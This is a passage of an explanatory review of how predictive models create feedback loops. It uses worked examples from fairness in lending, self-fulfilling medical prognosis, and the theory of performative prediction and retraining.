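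Refusals can discourage people from applying again. In one version of the model in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), approved applicants stay in the pool and refused applicants leave. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other in every round. If nobody new arrives, the next round has 600 and 300 applicants, and the one after that has 360 and 90, so the first group is then four times the size of the second. People who expect a refusal may also see no point in gaining the qualifications that would make them good candidates.

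### Approval rates and credit scores

Liu and colleagues asked whether common fairness rules help the group they are meant to protect once credit scores respond to lending. Their model covers a single round. If *ρ*(*x*) is the probability that someone with score *x* repays, a loan changes that person's score on average by

Δ(*x*) = 75 × *ρ*(*x*) − 150 × (1 − *ρ*(*x*)).

The change in a group's mean score is then

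Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*) × Δ(*x*),

where *π*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x* and *τ*(*x*) is the share of those people whom the lender approves. A loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Lenders usually need a higher chance than that. One that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even at 80%.

A hypothetical group A has five equal-sized bands, whose members repay with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The lender approves the safest people first.

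| Share of A approved | Repayment chance of the last band added | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 |

A lender that cares only about profit approves 20% of the group. Approving more than 20% and up to about 44% raises the group's mean score by more than that lender would. Between 44% and 65%, the score still rises, but by less than under the profit-only lender. At about 65% the score does not change, and above that it falls.

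The lender also serves a group B, in which 80% of members repay with probability 95% and the rest with probability 50%. Without a fairness rule, the lender would approve 80% of B. If approval rates must be equal, it has to choose one rate for both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on how large A is. The table also shows the result of equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay.

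| A's share of all applicants | Equal approval rates | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% of A approved, score −12.0 | 67% of A approved, score −1.5 |
| 30% | 60% of A approved, score +4.5 | 60% of A approved, score +4.5 |
| 50% | 40% of A approved, score +12.0 | 40% of A approved, score +12.0 |

When A is small, the lender would lose more by turning away good borrowers in B than by making bad loans in A, so it complies by lending to almost everyone in A. When A is half the population, it complies mainly by cutting approvals in B. The same rule can therefore produce the best possible result for A or a harmful one. Equality of opportunity does less harm in this example, but Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is better in every case, and that equality of opportunity can lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

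In this model, a lender that pursues only profit never lowers the mean score, because its loans are profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, and loans above 67% raise the borrower's score on average. If a default lost the lender only as much as a repayment earned, it would break even at 50%, and its loans between 50% and 67% would lower scores on average. Without a fairness rule, both groups' mean scores rise, but A's rises by 10.5 points and B's by 51, so the gap between them widens by about 40 points.

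Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and White borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity and profit-seeking had about the same effect as each other, and neither lowered that score. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it, because the lender was more cautious with everyone.

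The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the records underestimate how often a group repays. Suppose the people in group A with a recorded repayment chance of 70% actually repay 85% of the time. Each loan to them then raises the expected score by about 41 points instead of 7.5, so a rule that makes the lender approve more of them helps them much more.

Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the approval rate for A that most raises the group's mean score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve 40% of A whatever the group's size, and continue to approve 80% of B. For every 100 members of A, the extra 20 loans would lose 10 units, the same amount the lender earns on the 20 safest. The policy would still harm some borrowers. Of 20 with a 70% chance of repaying, about 14 would gain 75 points and six would lose 150.

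### Groups that leave because the model serves them badly

People also stop using a service that works badly for them, and then it has less data about people like them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop for services such as speech recognisers. In their model,

users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers,

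and the share who stay falls as the model's errors rise. Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and users leave at a rate equal to the error rate. A group with 10% errors settles at 10,000 users and a group with 50% errors at 2,000. The badly served group then supplies a sixth of the data, although just as many of its members try the service.

The loop can start even when the model is fair. In one simulation, both groups began with the same number of users, and a single rule classified both accurately. But the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Chance left one group with slightly fewer users. Retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller one.

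A simpler case from the same paper shows why equal service can be fragile. A service must give everyone the same setting, but one group wants +1 and the other wants −1. When the groups are the same size, the setting that minimises the average squared error is 0, which is equally good for both. Suppose the share of users who stay each round is e<sup>−error</sup>, and equal numbers of newcomers from each group replace those who leave. A group with 51% of the users will then have about 51.1% in the next round. The imbalance at first grows by about 10% per round, and eventually the setting suits only one group. This happens only if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other and users react strongly enough. A model flexible enough to serve both groups well would avoid this trade-off.

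Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on the people it serves worst. Their method ignores errors below a cutoff and gives extra weight to large ones, so it needs no record of who belongs to which group. In the 500-round simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. They consider the method unsuitable for loans, because the people for whom the model makes the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have faced discrimination.

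They also paid volunteers to copy out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English with the help of an autocomplete system, and asked them whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the remedy raised the share who said they would continue from 0.70 to 0.85. The researchers used these answers to simulate how user numbers would change over time. However, the participants were copying other people's tweets, and people who say they would leave may not actually do so.

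### Groups that stop investing in qualifications

In 1993, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled people who compare the cost of becoming qualified with the likely reward, then decide whether to do it. The model can have several equilibria, situations where neither the decision-maker nor the applicants have a reason to change what they do.

Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to anyone who gets it, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between zero and $10,000 across people. The employer uses a test that 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people pass. If it hires everyone who passes, qualifying raises a person's chance of a job by 80 percentage points. That is worth $8,000, so the 80% of people whose costs are below that qualify. If the employer hires nobody from a group, its members gain nothing by qualifying, so none do. The employer's low opinion of the group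 is then correct, although the group has the same abilities and costs as any other.

Starting conditions can decide which equilibrium a group reaches. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 are qualified at the start, and the employer hires people who pass its test only if at least half of them are qualified. With a separate rule for each group, only 32% of the group 2 members who pass are qualified, so the employer hires none of them. With a single rule for two groups of equal size, 87% of all those who pass are qualified, so the employer hires everyone who passes. Members of group 2 then have the same reason to qualify as members of group 1, and their qualification rate rises to 80%.

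*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2020) extended the Coate and Loury model to the kinds of data that machine learning uses. According to a Microsoft Research summary, separate rules for each group carry the same danger here. When no rule can identify qualified people without error, separate rules can keep a group's qualification rate at its low starting level where a joint rule would have raised it.

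Joint rules fail in a different way when the same score means different things in different groups. In the summary's example, qualified students in one group score above 1200 on an admissions test, and qualified students in a second group score above 1500. A university that sets its bar at 1400 turns away some qualified students from the first group, so fewer students in that group try to become qualified. The next year the university sees fewer qualified applicants scoring between 1200 and 1500 and raises the bar to 1500, which discourages the first group further. A bar of 1200 would favour the first group instead, because students in the second group could get in without being qualified and would gain less from becoming qualified.

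Subsidising the cost of qualifying raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run, whether or not an error-free rule existed. In the hiring example, group 2 needs to raise its rate to only 10% before the employer starts hiring the people who pass. According to the summary, subsidising test coaching, which improves only the score, could leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

### Equal decisions and equal wealth

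*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses over many rounds of simulated lending. Its simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on a standard dataset of adult incomes. Men start out wealthier. A repaid loan adds to the borrower's wealth, while a default or a refusal leaves it unchanged. Wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval raises the group's application rate for a while.

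The lender learns by trial and error to maximise profit plus a fairness term. Some fairness terms concern equality of opportunity in lending decisions, and the rest concern the groups' later wealth. The table shows results, averaged over ten runs, for five of the seven objectives, using a learning algorithm that accounts for how its lending changes future applications.

| What the lender pursued besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
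|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Small gap in approval of people who would repay | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Small gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| High total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
| High wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

Penalising unequal approval made almost no difference to wealth. The lender soon met the rule by bringing approval rates for men and women within one percentage point of each other, and the penalty had no effect after that. But men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The rule limits how the lender treats applicants but does not affect who applies. The share of women who received a loan in each simulated period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the same figure for men kept rising.

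Penalising the wealth gap almost eliminated the gap that opens when the lender pursues profit alone, and the lender still made about two thirds of the maximum profit. Almost everyone received a loan at some point under this penalty, whereas 15 to 26% of each group never did under the three objectives based on equality of opportunity.

Measuring wealth was not enough, because the other two wealth objectives overshot and women's wealth grew seven to ten times as much as men's. The learning algorithm also mattered. With the same wealth-gap penalty, a standard algorithm that ignored how its lending affected applications made only 0.37 million in profit, and women's wealth grew five times as much as men's.

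Palit and colleagues conclude that fairness over time requires a penalty on unequal outcomes. The simulation's design favours that conclusion. It scores each lender partly on the wealth gap, which the winning lender learned to reduce. Borrowers in Eutopia also lose nothing when they default, so the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about, where generous lending leaves a group worse off, cannot occur.

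### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

Eutopia's lender gave up a third of its profit for equality, but a fairer policy can sometimes leave a lender better off. Suppose an applicant has a 78% chance of repaying a lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The first loan loses 0.1 on average. If the applicant repays, however, their chance of repaying next time might rise to 86%, and a second loan would then earn 0.3 on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The chance to make a second loan is therefore worth 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.23 on average, so the lender gains about 0.13 over the two rounds.

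In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who also developed the SELLF algorithm described earlier, worked out when this happens. They compared policies that weight fairness differently, and judged each by the population it produces. They tested two ideas of fairness. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, reduces the burden on the worst-off group. Egalitarian fairness reduces the difference between groups, even if that means approving fewer people in the better-off group.

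They simulated 500,000 applicants using the same 2003 credit data as Liu and colleagues. With Rawlsian fairness and the usual gain of 75 points for repayment, for any weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1), some higher weight was better for either the lender or the worst-off group and no worse for the other. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the minimum for White applicants stayed the same. When repayment added 150 points, lending to marginal applicants was more beneficial, and the 0.19 threshold rose to 0.27.

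The lender did best by giving egalitarian fairness no weight. Egalitarian fairness raised the minimum score for White applicants, who made up 88% of all applicants, from about 600 to as high as 700. The lender lost more business from White applicants than it gained by lending to more Black applicants.

These comparisons leave out the cost of the first round. If an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying, and repayment again raises that chance by eight points, the first loan loses 0.25 on average and the second is worth 0.11. Approval looks worthwhile when only the second round is counted, but the lender loses money over both rounds.

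How the lender's success is measured also matters. In one test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. A lender judged on profit gained nothing by approving more Black applicants, but one judged on accuracy appeared to improve because it had harmed its borrowers. Those who defaulted became less creditworthy, so refusing them next time counted as a correct decision.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies how much profit a lender must give up to keep the groups' mean scores close together. Over a single round, the worst-case loss approaches the lender's whole profit as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the groups are almost identical. For example, suppose 990 out of 1,000 people in each group have the same low scores and are too risky for any loan. The remaining ten people in group A are good borrowers, while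 the remaining ten in group B are as risky as the other 990. Any loan to the ten good borrowers raises A's mean score and widens the gap, so a rule that the gap must not grow forbids every profitable loan.

Jabbari and Wang found that a simple investment policy does much better over many rounds. The lender approves everyone whose score is likely to rise, including people it loses money on at first but who become profitable as their scores rise. In the earlier example, these are the borrowers with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and made more money than a lender that maximised profit in each round. It also did better than two policies that limited the gap in each round.

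The proof for the basic version of this policy requires very reliable borrowers. If scores run from 0 to 100 and group A has a ten-point advantage, the people the lender invests in would have to repay at least about 99% of the time. The policy still worked in the simulation, where repayment was less predictable, so the proof's conditions may be stricter than necessary. The guarantee does not cover people who are too risky for the lender to invest in, and the permitted gap must be large enough to allow for them.

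A cap on scores helps explain why Jabbari and Wang are more optimistic than Palit and colleagues. Once people in the better-off group reach the maximum score, the others can catch up. In Eutopia, wealth has no maximum and wealthier groups apply more, so the gap tends to keep growing unless the lender acts to reduce it.

### What the models assume about people

These results depend on how borrowers respond to decisions, and the lending models make different assumptions about this.

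| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal | Later applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls | No change | Not modelled |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Score rises in most runs | Score falls | Score falls in most runs | Everyone returns |
| Jabbari and Wang | Score rises | Score falls | No change | Everyone returns |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | No change | Rise with wealth and recent approvals |

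Small differences in a model's assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether a loan helps an applicant. In most of their runs, Valdrighi and colleagues took 50 points off an applicant's score after a refusal. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, a loan is then better for the applicant's score, on average, than a refusal when the chance of repayment is above 44%. In Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal has no effect on the score, so the chance must be above 67%. A loan to someone with a 55% chance of repaying is therefore better than a refusal in the first model and worse in the second.

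Very little of this behaviour is based on measurement. The scores and repayment rates come from real credit data, but the researchers chose how many points people gain or lose, and Palit and colleagues also chose how strongly applications respond. The autocomplete survey asked people how they would react to a typing aid, not a loan. Palit and colleagues point out that ordinary credit datasets cannot supply the missing measurements because they are snapshots collected under one approval rule. Testing rules that might harm people would be unethical and could break lending law. A safer method is to compare people who score just above and just below a lender's existing cutoff. These people are nearly alike, so differences in their later scores and applications would mostly reflect the lender's decision.

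### Should a lender be judged by outcomes?

The case for judging a lender by outcomes is that rules about decisions can fail to prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. Eutopia's lender satisfied equality of opportunity while women gradually stopped applying. In Liu and colleagues' model, equal approval rates could lower the scores of the group they were meant to help. A lender that tracked scores or wealth would at least notice such harm.

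Aiming at an outcome also requires forecasting how each decision will affect people, and a wrong forecast can do harm. If a lender believes that borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying will gain from a loan, when on average they lose 15 points, an outcome target will lead it to make more of those loans. Equality of opportunity doesn't require this forecast, but the lender must still estimate which of the people it refused would have repaid.

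It is also hard to judge how far a lender is responsible for changes in borrowers' wealth. Liu and colleagues limited their model to one round partly because, over longer periods, economic conditions may affect borrowers more than lending decisions do. A lender could miss a wealth target because a local factory closed, or meet it because wages rose.

Outcome measures can also hide how a lender reached its target. A lender can narrow a wealth gap by lending less to the better-off group, which helps nobody in the worse-off one. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that equal group means do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. If a lender refuses a creditworthy applicant to balance two group averages, the applicant has a reasonable complaint, and a rule based on equality of opportunity would give that complaint more weight. Many of these policies, including some based on equality of opportunity,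 also set a different cutoff for each group, which lending law may not allow.

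## Medical predictions that make themselves true or false

A hospital usually learns how each case turned out, unlike a lender that has refused an applicant, but the treatment that followed the prediction has already affected the outcome. This can make a harmful model look accurate or an accurate one seem wrong.

### False alarms and fulfilled prophecies

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with hypothetical cases. In one, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will probably develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, it counts this one as a false alarm. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so doctors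 may stop trusting a model that helps their patients.

The other case concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. It is scarce and risky, so a hospital withholds it from patients if a model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. That patient and later transplant patients go without ECMO and die, and the retrained model lowers the prediction to 0%. Even if ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital's records cannot show whether it would now save these patients, because none of them receives it.

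Both are outcome loops. The sepsis loop is balancing, because a high predicted risk leads to fewer recorded cases. The ECMO loop is reinforcing.

### Deaths after doctors withdraw life support

There is evidence from real patients that doctors' own prognoses can also be self-fulfilling. Most deaths among people resuscitated from cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life support because doctors expect a poor recovery. Each death then seems to confirm the prognosis, and a model trained on the records would learn to predict death for such patients.

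In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest and treated at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when doctors may have limited their care, so nobody knows what full treatment would have achieved for them. Small panels drawn from 38 experts reviewed every case. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive, and in 16% the whole panel thought so.

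A 1% chance is a low threshold, and the figures drop to 14% and about 1% if it is raised to 10%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates. Even so, the missing outcomes leave a lot of room for error. About 26% of all the patients had a good outcome, but the figure would have been 86% if everyone in the uncertain group had recovered.

Patients who stay on life support provide a better test. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Sixteen had at least two bad results within two weeks on standard tests of things such as brain activity and eye reflexes, and none of them had a good outcome a year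 later.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a small chance of recovery, but Goetze and colleagues cite larger Korean and Italian studies that found the same. Two or more bad test results therefore seem to reflect real brain damage. However, fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had this combination. The risk of a self-fulfilling prognosis is greater for patients whose test results are less clear.

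### How a harmful model can score better

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when using a model can harm patients without lowering its AUC.

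Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only patients who are likely to survive six months, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Suppose that when everyone is treated, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours do. The hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it only 20 of those 100 patients survive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

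Average survival falls from 50% to 40%. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who came from the group with the better prognosis and the share of deaths that came from the second group. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, and the AUC rises to about 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has made the second group's prospects worse.

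Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group's outcomes are worse than under the old treatment policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on past data, if the treatment harms nobody and goes only to the group with the better prognosis. This could plausibly happen in practice, since doctors already use one prognostic score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

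A model that helps doctors prevent illness can score worse as a result. Suppose a model identifies 100 untreated patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 20% risk. Doctors then give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 25%. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54. If the drug had cut the risk to 10%, the AUC would have been 0.40, which is worse than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

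The table shows how van Amsterdam and colleagues infer harm or benefit from the change in AUC.

| Who receives treatment under the model | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
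| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These inferences rest on the strict assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats exactly one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients does not change. Only one group's treatment then changes, so whether the AUC rises or falls shows whether that group did better or worse. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone alike. The researchers recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper test.

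### When predictions stay accurate

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. This check would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But it would also flag the heart-attack model, which predicted a 40% risk for people whose risk the drug had lowered to 25%.

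Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, yet half the patients would have avoided pointless side effects. The theorem shows that the model has not changed the outcome it predicts, but patients may also care about other outcomes.

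### Retraining on the results

If the hospital retrains the radiotherapy model on its new records, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%. This makes the model calibrated again, and makes the case for withholding treatment look stronger.

The same process can perpetuate past under-treatment. Suppose two groups are equally ill, and 60% of patients survive with treatment and 20% without it. Doctors used to treat everyone in the first group but only half of the second, so the records show survival rates of 60% and 40%. If the hospital now reserves treatment for patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 50%, nobody in the second group receives it. Their survival rate falls to 20%, and the next model predicts that rate for them. As with the health-cost model, the records are accurate but reflect unequal care.

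Retraining can also make a useful warning disappear. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms would die without extra care, and a model's warnings lead doctors to give that care, which reduces the death rate to 30%. A model retrained on these outcomes predicts a 30% risk. If doctors act only on risks above 40%, they stop giving the extra care and the death rate returns to 50%.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict death. They then relabelled some of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if doctors had acted on the model's warnings, and retrained the model on the altered records. They always set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of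 deaths.

When the warnings prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. In the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

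It is unclear how much of this loss came from successful treatment, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe died from neglect. Such deaths are hard to predict from the records. Average specificity over all rounds was 0.60 when the model had no influence, 0.48 when it prevented 5% of predicted deaths and 0.41 when it prevented 50%. Most of the loss had therefore occurred at 5%, which would make sense if neglect caused much of it. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages the model even without neglect, but these figures do not separate the two effects.

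### Several models in one hospital

Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that follow it, so the records contain patients who showed dangerous signs but survived. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When using the first model prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, the data contained 18 fewer deaths and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When it prevented 50%, the data contained 185 fewer deaths and specificity fell to 0.54. The AUC changed much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most.

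A third experiment ran both models side by side. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may be out of date. If doctors acted on 10% of the alerts, fewer than 1% of the 23,053 predictions from each model became invalid. If they acted on 75%, about 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid. These figures are probably too high, because the simulation treated a prediction as invalid whenever doctors acted on the other model's alert, even though a small change in treatment might leave the predicted risk almost the same.

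Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions doctors act on, but this does not solve the problem by itself. They tried removing the affected patients from the training data and, separately, adding a feature that marked them, but neither fully restored performance. Removing patients also excludes many of the sickest people. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the ECMO case, though, this would leave the hospital relying on records from before it adopted the model, which don't cover newer treatment.

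### Testing the treatment policy

An accuracy check compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients whose care the model influenced. To find out whether the model helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to similar patients without it. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is a weak substitute, because other treatments and the patient population may have changed over the same period.

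Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of caregivers to work with or without the model. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would reveal the harm, since about 40% of patients would survive where doctors used the model and 50% elsewhere, even though the AUC was higher with the model in use. The trial tests the whole decision system, including how doctors respond to the predictions. Units without the model also keep producing records that the model has not influenced.

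Such trials are expensive and slow. Detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40% takes roughly 400 patients in each arm, and more when whole units are randomised together. Detecting a fall to 48% takes about 25 times as many. Balcarcel and colleagues add that medical practice may change before a trial ends, and that results from one hospital may not apply to another. Even if a trial shows that one version of a model is safe, a retrained version may not be.

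Developers can reduce the problem by predicting each patient's outcome under each possible treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. For fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. For slow-growing tumours, it would predict 60% with or without it. The hospital would then treat the patients who would benefit instead of those with the best prognosis.

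This needs data on similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment, and a way to account for why doctors treated some and not others. The radiotherapy hospital had treated everyone, so its records could not show what happens without treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that withholding a recommended treatment from some patients to collect this data raises an ethical dilemma. Withholding it is easiest to justify when doctors do not know whether the treatment helps.

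## What repeated retraining converges to

Repeated retraining stabilizes some of the models described so far but not others. The lender's model in the first calculation stabilized with an error of 4 points. The model at the hospital whose warnings disappeared would never stabilize, because its predictions would keep alternating between 50% and 30% as doctors started and stopped giving extra care.

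### Stable and optimal models

The general theory of this problem began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes or the population it is about. The theory represents this effect with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and gives the data that will exist once the model is in use. Standard machine learning assumes the data are the same whichever model is used.

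A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. An example with the same mathematics as one in the paper shows how the two can differ. Suppose a website shows two videos, and with neutral placement viewers click on the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The site promotes videos with high predicted click rates, so each percentage point of prediction above 50% adds 0.3 points to a video's actual click rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3.

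| Model | Prediction for first video | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with neutral placement | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The figures for the second video are the mirror image, so the optimal model predicts 25% and the actual rate is 32.5%. The optimal model exaggerates, but it has the lowest error because exaggerating makes clicks more predictable. It also widens the gap between the videos' click rates to 35 percentage points, compared with 29 under the stable model and 20 with neutral placement. If the site retrained the optimal model, the predictions would move back towards the stable ones.

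Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer only has to refit the model to the data it produced and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other possible model would produce.

### When retraining settles

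The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity *ε* is how far the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The other two describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The curvature *γ* is how sharply the loss rises away from its lowest point, and *β* limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

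*ρ* = *ε* × *β* / *γ* < 1.

Curvature matters because when the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, many model settings are almost equally good, so a small change in the data can move the best one a long way. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *ρ*. Removing 99% of the distance takes at most 7 rounds if *ρ* is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

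The paper tests this on a simulated lender that used real credit data. Borrowers changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky, without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers could change their features only slightly, and diverged when they could change them a lot. The paper also proves that if the loss is curved enough, every stable model is close to every optimal one when *ε* is small.

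### A formula for strong feedback

The theorem is of little use for systems whose predictions strongly affect outcomes, such as a video site that decides what people see. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies these systems with a simpler model. The average recorded outcome is *s* + *g* × *p*, where *p* is the prediction, *s* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the prediction, and *g* is the feedback strength. For a lender, *s* could be the default rate it would see if it predicted no risk and charged everyone its lowest interest rate.

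At each retraining, the lender picks the new prediction *a* that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, *d* × *a*², which discourages large predictions. If *m* is the average recorded outcome, the slope of this total is 2(*a* − *m*) + 2*da*, which is zero when *a* = *m*/(1 + *d*). The prediction therefore follows the rule

*p* (next round) = (*s* + *g* × *p* (this round)) / (1 + *d*).

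At a stable point the prediction no longer changes, so (1 + *d*)*p* = *s* + *gp*, which gives

*p*\* = *s* / (1 + *d* − *g*).

Subtracting this from the rule shows that each round multiplies the distance from *p*\* by *g*/(1 + *d*). Retraining therefore converges to *p*\* from any starting point if *g* is between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*. Without a penalty, this is the rule from the first lending calculation, with *s* in place of the recording error.

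If *s* is 10%, *g* is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the prediction settles at 20%. It is accurate, since 20% of borrowers do default, but the lender's own interest rates cause half of those defaults.

If *g* is 1.5, the prediction rises to 100%. A penalty of *d* = 1 stops this, and the prediction settles at 20%. The actual default rate is then 40%, because this penalty always halves the prediction. A lender that doubled the predictions before setting interest rates would undo the penalty, since borrowers respond to the rates they are charged.

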